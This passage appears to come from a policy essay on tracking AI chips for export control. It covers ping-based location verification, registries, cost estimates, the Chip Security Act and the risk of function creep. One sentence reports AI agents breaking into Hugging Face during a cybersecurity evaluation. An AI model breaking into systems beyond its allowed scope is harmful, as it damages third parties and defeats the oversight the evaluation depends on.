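Most AI chip tracking is still only a proposal, so researchers can't yet trace how its uses have widened, as they did with Denmark's DNA database after police had used it for years. But engineers and legislators have described what data it would produce and who would hold it, and those choices limit what anyone could later use it for.

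The stated purpose of tracking AI chips is narrow, which is to help enforce US export restrictions. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of these chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

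Chips are easier to smuggle because they change hands so often. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few resources to trace chips through these sales. Location verification means any method of checking that an exported chip is where its seller or owner says it is. It would give BIS leads to investigate, and smugglers would have to spend money to evade it.

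### Timing a signal

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which calculates the farthest a chip could be from a trusted server by timing a signal to the chip and back. The server, called a landmark, is at a known location and sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and returns the result. The server records how long the reply took and checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered.

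Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the signal had at most 3 milliseconds to travel in each direction, so the chip is within about 600 km:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because some radio links are faster than fibre. At that speed, the chip must be within 900 km, since no equipment can send a signal faster.

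Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a reply from the chip in 6 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The chip is therefore not in China, although it could be in Singapore. A 6-millisecond reply to a landmark server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. The reply would have to arrive within roughly 0.9 milliseconds to do that.

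Replies take longer than the physical minimum because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre estimate, so a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. An owner can also delay a reply deliberately, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A ping can therefore prove that a chip is close to a landmark, but not that it is far away.

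Because the chip must sign each answer, a smuggler who left a decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur would have to forward each question to the real chip in China, which would take too long. If he extracted the chip's secret key, the decoy could answer by itself and the trick would work. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also warns that private fibre lines with little traffic can carry signals faster than inspectors expect if they estimate distance from typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit.

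With several landmarks, inspectors can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap. According to IAPS, these methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and equipment for faking them costs as little as $200.

### What the pings would reveal

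A single successful ping shows that a particular chip is switched on, connected and within some distance of a server, but not which building it is in, who is using it or what it is computing. IAPS says the method would not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring, because it lets owners make claims about a chip's location that others can check. That description fits a voluntary scheme better than a legal requirement, under which an owner who declined to answer would attract attention.

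A missing response is also ambiguous, because a smuggler may have disconnected the chip, or it may have broken down or be sitting in a warehouse.

Over a long series of pings, a jump in a chip's usual reply time from 2 to 30 milliseconds may mean that the owner has moved it, though a change of network provider could have the same effect. IAPS suggests that regulators could also look for large clusters of active chips in a region, which might indicate that somebody is training an AI model there, and roughly estimate the model's size. If BIS had collected the pings only to find smuggled chips, looking for AI training would be a secondary use, and it would need no new equipment on the chips.

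### Six layers of data

A government might want to know more about a chip than its location. The table separates six layers of data, which different organisations would hold.

| Layer | What it would contain | Likely holder | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A serial number and a secret key that proves it | The chip's designer | Exists in modern AI chips |
| Location bound | A maximum distance from a server, with the time | Whoever runs the servers | Engineers have demonstrated it |
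| Chip registry | Each chip's holder and intended location | BIS, chip designers or a third party | Proposed |
| Chip telemetry | Health, temperature, power use and load | The data centre, and possibly the chip's designer | Exists |
| Cloud customer identity | Who rents the chip | The cloud company | Companies keep their own records |
| Workload | What kind of computation the chip is running | The chip's user, and partly the cloud company | Outside verification is still a research topic |

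The identity layer is the most developed. Grunewald told Transformer that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and that companies already use this feature commercially. Engineers have demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, noted that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the key needed for location checks.

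A chip registry records who holds each chip and where it is supposed to be. IAPS suggests that each entry might contain the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the place or country where it operates. The registry makes the pings useful, because a chip near Kuala Lumpur is suspicious only if it is registered somewhere else.

Chip telemetry is data that a chip or its software reports about itself. Data centres already collect it with Nvidia's management software, mainly to find faulty chips and avoid wasting expensive capacity. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let customers monitor the health and inventory of all their chips. According to Transformer, Nvidia says its chips can already gather the telemetry that location checks would use. Data on how hard chips are working reveals more about the owner's business than their location does. If thousands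 of chips run at full power for six weeks straight, for example, their owner is probably training a large model.

Customer identity matters because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one, and every ping will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

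Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a chip is running. An inspector might want to distinguish training an AI model from running a weather simulation, ideally without seeing the model or the data. This could reveal a forbidden use of a chip that is in the right place with the right owner, which none of the other layers can do reliably. It is also the hardest layer to justify as a way to find smuggled chips, since BIS can tell that a chip is in the wrong country without knowing what it computes.

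### One body for every chip

Chips could report to many separate companies or to one central body. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise published with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026, recommends a centralised system. A single entity would know each chip's intended location and would have to report any chip that was elsewhere, even if the chip had changed hands several times.

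Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 chips to a distributor, who sells them to a reseller, who sells them to a shell company in Malaysia. If each holder must report on its own chips, the duty ends up with the shell company, which is the least likely to report honestly and may no longer exist when BIS contacts it. If a central body tracks the chips instead, the shell company could still lie about a resale, but the body could notice that the chips had stopped responding from Malaysia.

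CSET says the central body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. It separately recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Chip designers have such a conflict because they earn money from sales that an honest report might stop.

CSET would introduce this system in stages. Companies could first use any method that met CSET's standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. After a test period, BIS could decide which methods to require. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four standards. CSET expects inspectors to follow up leads from the pings.

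The argument for centralisation is convincing as far as smuggling goes, because smugglers exploit gaps between holders. But centralisation would also give one organisation a current list of who holds advanced chips and where, which other agencies might want for their own reasons. The central body could limit access by keeping the list and telling BIS only about chips that failed a check, but CSET's proposal also allows BIS to hold the list itself.

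### Why the cost estimates differ

Published estimates range from less than $1 million in total to more than $12 million a year, but they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | A software-only system, set up and maintained for several years | Under $1 million |
| IAPS, as Transformer reports it | 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |
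| Congressional Budget Office | Extra BIS staff under the Chip Security Act, 2026–2031 | $12 million |

IAPS's lower estimate cannot include the large server network. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for ten servers over four years and leave nothing for the software. IAPS was costing a simple system that uses chips' existing hardware, and Transformer describes the figure as the cost of a software update. The higher estimate is based on new landmarks near the world's major data centres. An operator might save much of that money by renting existing servers, since the H100 demonstration ran on Google's cloud.

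The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), does not include the cost of servers. The $12 million would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Firms that do not need an export licence would also have to supply information on request, but the office expects them to have it already.

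CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers estimated the cost of pings and inspections, and the number of diverted chips each would find, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This makes the choice between them fairly clear if the model is sound, but all the scenarios come from that model, so running many of them doesn't test its assumptions. Feldgoise said nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra costs would deter.

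Even the highest of the three estimates is small compared with the trade. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. None of the estimates includes the sales Nvidia could lose if foreign customers distrust chips that report to American servers, which could be the larger cost for the company.

Companies have also questioned whether the method would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that when he spoke privately with Nvidia's staff, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they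 never put it in writing.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. Its sponsors introduced it in both houses of Congress in May 2025 and have changed it substantially since. The original House bill, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export.

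In June 2026 Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) allows a year and calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the department chooses. The mechanism could be a ping, a periodic inspection, a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or anything else the department finds convincing.

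| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each chip's location and user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who must supply data for the record | Holders of export licences | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips |
| Aims of the later study | Include any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce considers appropriate | Mainly export compliance, smuggling, US technology leadership and industry's concerns |
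| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Not named |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study it | Not named |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The text does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Mechanisms that the study supports | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

The later study is the bill's built-in route from location checks to other kinds of monitoring. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce could have added a workload check for almost any foreign policy reason, and this would have been hard to call function creep because the stated purpose already covered it. The 2026 amendment narrows the purpose considerably, but it still requires Commerce to examine any other method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Workload verification could plausibly be one of those methods, even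 though the amendment no longer names it.

The clause on kill switches is also weaker than a ban. A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing disables or restricts it outside a permitted area. Under the clause, nothing in the amendment may be read as directing Commerce to require either. Commerce would therefore have no duty under the amendment to require a kill switch, but no explicit prohibition would stop it from trying. A separate clause preserves the department's other powers under export law. A ban would have to bar Commerce from requiring a kill switch under this or any other law.

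Other limits are firmer. The amendment's requirements would not apply to chips in the United States or to chips not meant for data centres. Commerce would also have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and security risks when assessing further mechanisms. The amendment applies the confidentiality section of existing export law, which restricts public disclosure. However, it does not set a date for deleting entries in the chip record or list the purposes for which officials may consult the record.

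Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version between these two, which a House committee approved in March 2026. That version required companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" such a duty. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that the committee's version made the record of chips optional. She wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

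### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), described the bill as a measure against smuggling to foreign adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill gained urgency when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a week before the vote, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

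Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to a July news item on Senator Jim Banks's website (*Tech*, 2026), the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's remained stalled.

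Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, seems to have been the last obstacle within Congress. He first supported the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Scott's was the final approval they needed, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Until they do, the June amendment is only a guide to the law's provisions on kill switches, further mechanisms and the record of who holds each chip.

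## Which drivers would act on AI chip tracking

Supporters of chip tracking describe a system that would reveal only a chip's approximate location. Critics fear back doors, extra costs and a loss of trust in American products. Both sides argue mostly about how the system would work at launch, and less about how its uses might widen later.

### What supporters and critics say

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the supporters' case that a ping would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, could not slow it down or disable it, and would not reveal what it was computing. Companies would keep the location data themselves and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group adds that data centres already record each chip's temperature and power use, which reveal more than a rough location.

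Supporters also think tracking would help American exporters. In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the same group argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. The bill's sponsors are more cautious about what the checks can achieve, and concede in a March 2026 letter, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, that no tool is foolproof.

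Two of the group's assurances are overstated. It says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says the bill does not require them. It also says the data would stay with companies, but the June 2026 amendment lets the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user.

In August 2025, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building remote controls into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared such chips to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also gave the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read the messages the device protected. Security researchers found flaws in it, and the government dropped it after a public backlash.

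The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, 2026). China's internet regulator showed some of this distrust in 2025, when it demanded documents about an alleged back door in Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). Nvidia denied that there was one. The regulator has an interest in discrediting American export controls, but other foreign buyers could share its concern.

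Few of these objections concern function creep. Costs, delays and lost sales are commercial problems that would arise even if nobody widened the system. A back door is a security problem from the day the chip ships, because anyone who discovers it can use it. The Clipper Chip's announced design, for example, included government access. Fear of expansion, by contrast, applies even to a system that is cheap, secure and harmless at first.

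Some critics of chip tracking prefer alternatives that would collect more information. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer recommends smarter vetting of customers and "more robust cloud infrastructure monitoring" instead of location checks. Monitoring a cloud company could show who rents its chips and how much they use them, while a location check shows only roughly where a chip is.

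### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

One monitoring tool for AI chips has already gained a new purpose. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that customers would install themselves. Nvidia designed it to help data centres find overheating or failing chips and stay within their energy budgets. TechSpot reported at the time that it also showed the chips' physical location.

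On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

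A maintenance tool became a way to enforce export controls in less than a year, without a new law requiring it. This is probably not function creep by Koops's definition, because Nvidia announced the change in a press release and reporters immediately recognised its importance. But the change removed an important protection, because neoclouds outside the United States can no longer refuse monitoring software that Nvidia had defended in 2025 as optional and under the user's control.

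The case also resembles the Flock searches, which officials could run before they had a strong motive to. Nvidia could display a chip's location before political pressure gave it a reason to make customers prove that location to the government.

Beyond this case, any forecast about chip tracking is an inference from other monitoring systems, because no government has run a chip-tracking system long enough for researchers to study how its uses changed.

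### Investment

Officials would probably feel little need to justify past spending by expanding chip tracking, because even the highest published cost estimate for a network of servers is modest. They could abandon the network without much embarrassment. But the low cost also makes the system easy to extend. Supporters point out that pings need only a software update, and a later update could add another function just as cheaply.

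Suppliers have a stronger motive. In June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, and NBC News points out that they would probably benefit from its requirements. One of them, GeoComply, helps companies such as the BBC and the betting firm FanDuel restrict their services to approved places. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026) had already urged Congress to pass the bill.

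Suppose the law covers 5 million chips and a supplier charges $10 a year to check each one, earning $50 million in annual revenue. If the Commerce Department later required a report on each chip's workload, and the supplier charged another $4 a year per chip for it, the supplier's annual revenue would rise by $20 million. The supplier would gain from the wider requirement even if the government had spent almost nothing on the system.

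Exporters could also come to favour more monitoring if it helped them sell more chips. The companies' letter claimed that verification would lead to faster export approvals and larger deals. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS has already made one type of export authorisation conditional on the applicant being able to verify that chips had not left the intended country.

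Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, worried that new export rules would slow down honest customers. But he said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped it get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A company in his position might also accept a workload check if that helped it get approval.

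The firms selling location checks face a much larger industry that opposes the mandate. Nvidia also gives Fleet Intelligence away, which limits what anyone else can charge for a similar service. Investment would therefore probably be a weak driver of function creep, and the prospect of future sales would matter more than past spending.

### Cheap data

The ease of reusing existing data would be a much stronger driver, mainly because of the chip registry. A list of reply times is of little use to an official who does not know who owns the chips. IAPS says that location checks would be more effective with a central registry, and that registry would also identify the owners.

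Suppose an official wants to know which companies in a country hold more than 1,000 advanced chips. Without a registry, she might have to contact 300 manufacturers, distributors and resellers. If each took two hours of staff time at $50 an hour, the search would cost $30,000, and some companies would refuse to help. With a registry, she could find out in five minutes for about $4. In Surden's terms, scattered sales records give chip owners a structural right, which the registry would remove.

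Designers could limit who may search the registry, but they could not avoid this problem by leaving the registry out, because the pings depend on it.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that location checks can show when a chip is in use as well as where. If 5,000 chips in one building all began answering location checks in the same week, an analyst could infer that a new computing cluster had opened.

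Supporters argue that companies already collect more revealing data. If that is true, the government could learn how heavily chips are used by asking for that data, without building anything. The software behind Fleet Intelligence monitors usage, configuration and errors. Nvidia describes the BIS audits as covering only identity and location, but adding usage would probably take little extra work.

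The registry would describe companies' equipment, whereas a plate database shows where people go. This is a good reason to think wider use of the registry would usually do less harm. It does not make wider use less likely, and could make it more likely if officials felt there was little to lose.

### Agencies

BIS itself would have little reason to look for new uses, because it would struggle with the original one. Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". Suppose the system covers a million chips and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, miss a check each month, mostly because of faults and network problems. If BIS had only the ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate to handle these, each would have to deal with about 25 every working day.

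A shortage of staff could still widen access to the system. BIS might ask larger agencies to help it follow up leads, and give them access to the data in return. The DEA's plate reader programme grew through a similar exchange, in which local police gave the DEA their images and gained access to the programme.

Other agencies could find the registry useful for their own work. The uses in this table are hypothetical:

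| Who might ask | What they might want to know | Data they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Which foreign companies are building large AI clusters | Registry and ping history |
| Sanctions officials | Whether a sanctioned person controls chips through another company | Registry and company ownership records |
| Tax authorities | Whether a company has declared all the chips it owns | Registry |
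| AI safety regulators | Who may be training an unusually powerful model | Registry, chip telemetry and workload data |

Three of these uses would need little or no new data from the chips, so the main obstacles would be legal. Sanctions and intelligence officials seem most likely to ask for the data, because their work is closest to export enforcement. A tax authority would gain less, since it can already demand a company's accounts.

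Early proposals defined the system's users fairly loosely. In its 2024 report, IAPS used "regulator" for any party with an interest in verifying or regulating where AI chips are or how people use them. It also suggested that location checks could make new ways to govern AI possible. However, IAPS also described a narrower version that would only check whether chips were in restricted countries, and thought this was probably worth adding as soon as possible.

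Other parts of the government have already given BIS a new task. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on companies that use American chips remotely. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) This supports the view that agencies often take on new work because others assign it.

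Nvidia is also setting up a national security team that will work with the intelligence community. The team gives intelligence agencies people to ask for data from Fleet Intelligence, although its creation does not show that they will receive any.

The best reply, based on Wilson's theory, is that an agency that values its autonomy may refuse to share the registry, particularly if companies would cooperate less once they knew intelligence agencies could search it. This reply has some force because BIS depends heavily on companies for information. Most of the pressure from agencies to broaden the system would therefore probably come from outside BIS.

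### Adjacent threats

Adjacent threats would probably be the strongest driver, because one of them, Chinese companies renting chips abroad, has already led to a rule change. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with some exceptions.

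Pings cannot reveal a breach of the remote access rule. To enforce it, officials need to know who rents the chips and how much computing each customer uses. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, reports that one aim is to stop companies in these countries from training advanced AI models. Checking directly for such training would require workload verification.

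The government's existing rules about customers are hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences that require chip buyers in China to document downstream users and block unauthorised remote access. It warns that shell companies can hide who really benefits, and that chips can be redirected after they arrive. If officials cannot trust paperwork about customers, they may want evidence from the chips themselves.

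The timing of the rule also fits Higgs's account of crises. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. But the Commerce Department had already proposed identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its aim.

Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, Newsroom America reports. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Officials could then use chip mechanisms to control who may run a chip, as well as to find smuggled chips.

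One proposal, from rebuilding.tech, would give companies better access to foreign markets if their chips include security features that make it harder to misuse AI. Rehman hopes the record of chips can be used to verify a treaty. Data from a national enforcement system would then serve an international one, the reverse of the tsunami agreements.

Accidents could add to the pressure to broaden chip tracking. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A legislator could cite this as a reason to monitor what chips are running, or to require a way to stop them.

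Location checks would not have prevented the break-in, which did not involve smuggled chips. The June amendment also exempts chips in the United States. A legislator who wanted to prevent similar attacks would therefore have to argue for a different system, though the existing one would provide a precedent and much of the equipment.

Supporters of wider monitoring have a strong argument that these dangers may be serious enough to justify it, and that a licence to operate chips is not function creep if Congress openly debates and approves it. Foster has announced his plan long before introducing the bill, which gives opponents time to respond. The argument is weaker for the further mechanisms in the June amendment, because the Commerce Department could require them without another vote in Congress.

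### Public visibility

Chip owners are a reliable fire alarm, in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. They are much better placed to notice an expansion than the motorists whom Flock's cameras record. A company that has spent $300 million on chips will have engineers who can examine the tracking software and lawyers who read changes to the rules. The industry also has lobbyists. The Chip Security Act became narrower between May 2025 and June 2026, and Rehman suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened its deadlines.

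The companies that rent chips are less likely to notice. Nvidia said that customers would control its monitoring software, but by customers it meant data centre operators. A start-up that rents 100 chips from an operator may not know that the software is there, and has no obvious way to learn whether an official has asked about its usage. The operator could object on the start-up's behalf, but might prefer to keep good relations with Nvidia and BIS.

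The June amendment exempts chips in the United States, and Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds elsewhere. These limits seem sensible, but they also mean that few American voters would have a personal reason to object. Naarttijärvi found that surveillance in Sweden expanded most easily when people thought it would affect somebody else. A chip system that monitors only foreigners would fit that pattern.

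Nvidia has a reason to speak up for its foreign customers because they can buy other chips, even though they can't vote in American elections. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports on one such effort, the company's attempts to reassure regulators and the public. This incentive is the best reply to the fear of hidden expansion, but it works only if somebody outside the government learns about the new use. Export law restricts public disclosure of the information companies provide. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for a journalist to obtain a search log like the one from Danville.

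Weak visibility would therefore do little to drive uses that burden chip owners. It would be a stronger driver of uses that affect only the owners' customers, or that happen inside the government after it receives the data.

### Would the proposed limits work?

CSET's proposal to have an independent body run the servers would mainly address conflicts of interest, but the body could also shield the data from agencies that want it. If the body were paid per check, it would gain from adding checks, so a fixed fee would be safer. Independence would not protect the data from a court order or a new law. BIS would also have to create a way to certify such a body. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that no accreditation system exists yet for outside auditors, who could do some of the same work.

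Collecting less data more directly addresses the problem that stored data is easy to search. If a server pings each of a company's 10,000 chips every hour and stores every reply, it creates 87.6 million records a year. If it keeps only the latest date each chip passed a check, overwriting the previous date, it needs 10,000 records. An investigator could still see roughly when a chip disappeared, but could not reconstruct when the company switched its chips on and off.

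Limiting how long reply times are stored would deprive investigators of some evidence. A history of reply times might show that a smuggler had tested a decoy before moving the chips, and after a few embarrassing failures BIS could make a reasonable case for keeping the full record. Sweden's experience suggests that legislators would then treat the limit as an obstacle. To guard against such a rollback, Congress could set the storage period in law instead of leaving it to the Commerce Department.

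A ban on secondary use would counter the pressure from agencies and adjacent threats. The tsunami agreements are a good model because they let approved recipients use the data for only one purpose and forbid them to pass it on. A similar rule for chips could limit the registry to finding illegally diverted chips and bind any agency that received a copy. In the earlier formula, this would raise L, the legal and political burden of a search, for every official the ban covers.

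Congress could later repeal the ban, but forcing it to do so in public is most of what the ban can achieve. The ban would also need careful wording because "export enforcement" would now include the remote access rule. If the ban allowed any search for that purpose, BIS could move from locating chips to monitoring the customers who rent them.

An expiry date would require legislators to reconsider the system, but Sweden renewed its temporary surveillance laws several times and later made them permanent. Expiry might work better for chip tracking, because ending a cheap system wastes little money. It would be more useful if the law lapsed unless the Commerce Department had published how many diverted chips the system had found, what it had cost and which agencies had searched it. CSET says the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention, and this deadline would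 give Congress a reason to examine them.

Privacy-preserving hardware could protect owners without relying on officials to follow the rules. In one possible design, a sealed processor would receive the pings, compare them with the registry and report only whether each chip was in a permitted country. BIS could not search for large clusters, because it would never receive the pings. The protection would be strongest if nobody could change the processor's task with a software update, but engineers would then struggle to correct mistakes.

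The same kind of hardware could also encourage broader monitoring. If a chip could prove that it had not trained a forbidden model, without revealing anything else about its work, many of the objections to workload verification would disappear. Legislators who would never let BIS inspect a company's computations might accept such a proof. That could be good, especially for a treaty whose members don't trust one another, but it would mean more monitoring of chips, even though each check would reveal less.

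These limits would also have to take effect before other agencies received the data. Cities that restricted outside access to their plate readers could not be sure of getting back copies already on HIDTA's servers, and BIS would have the same problem with a registry it had shared.
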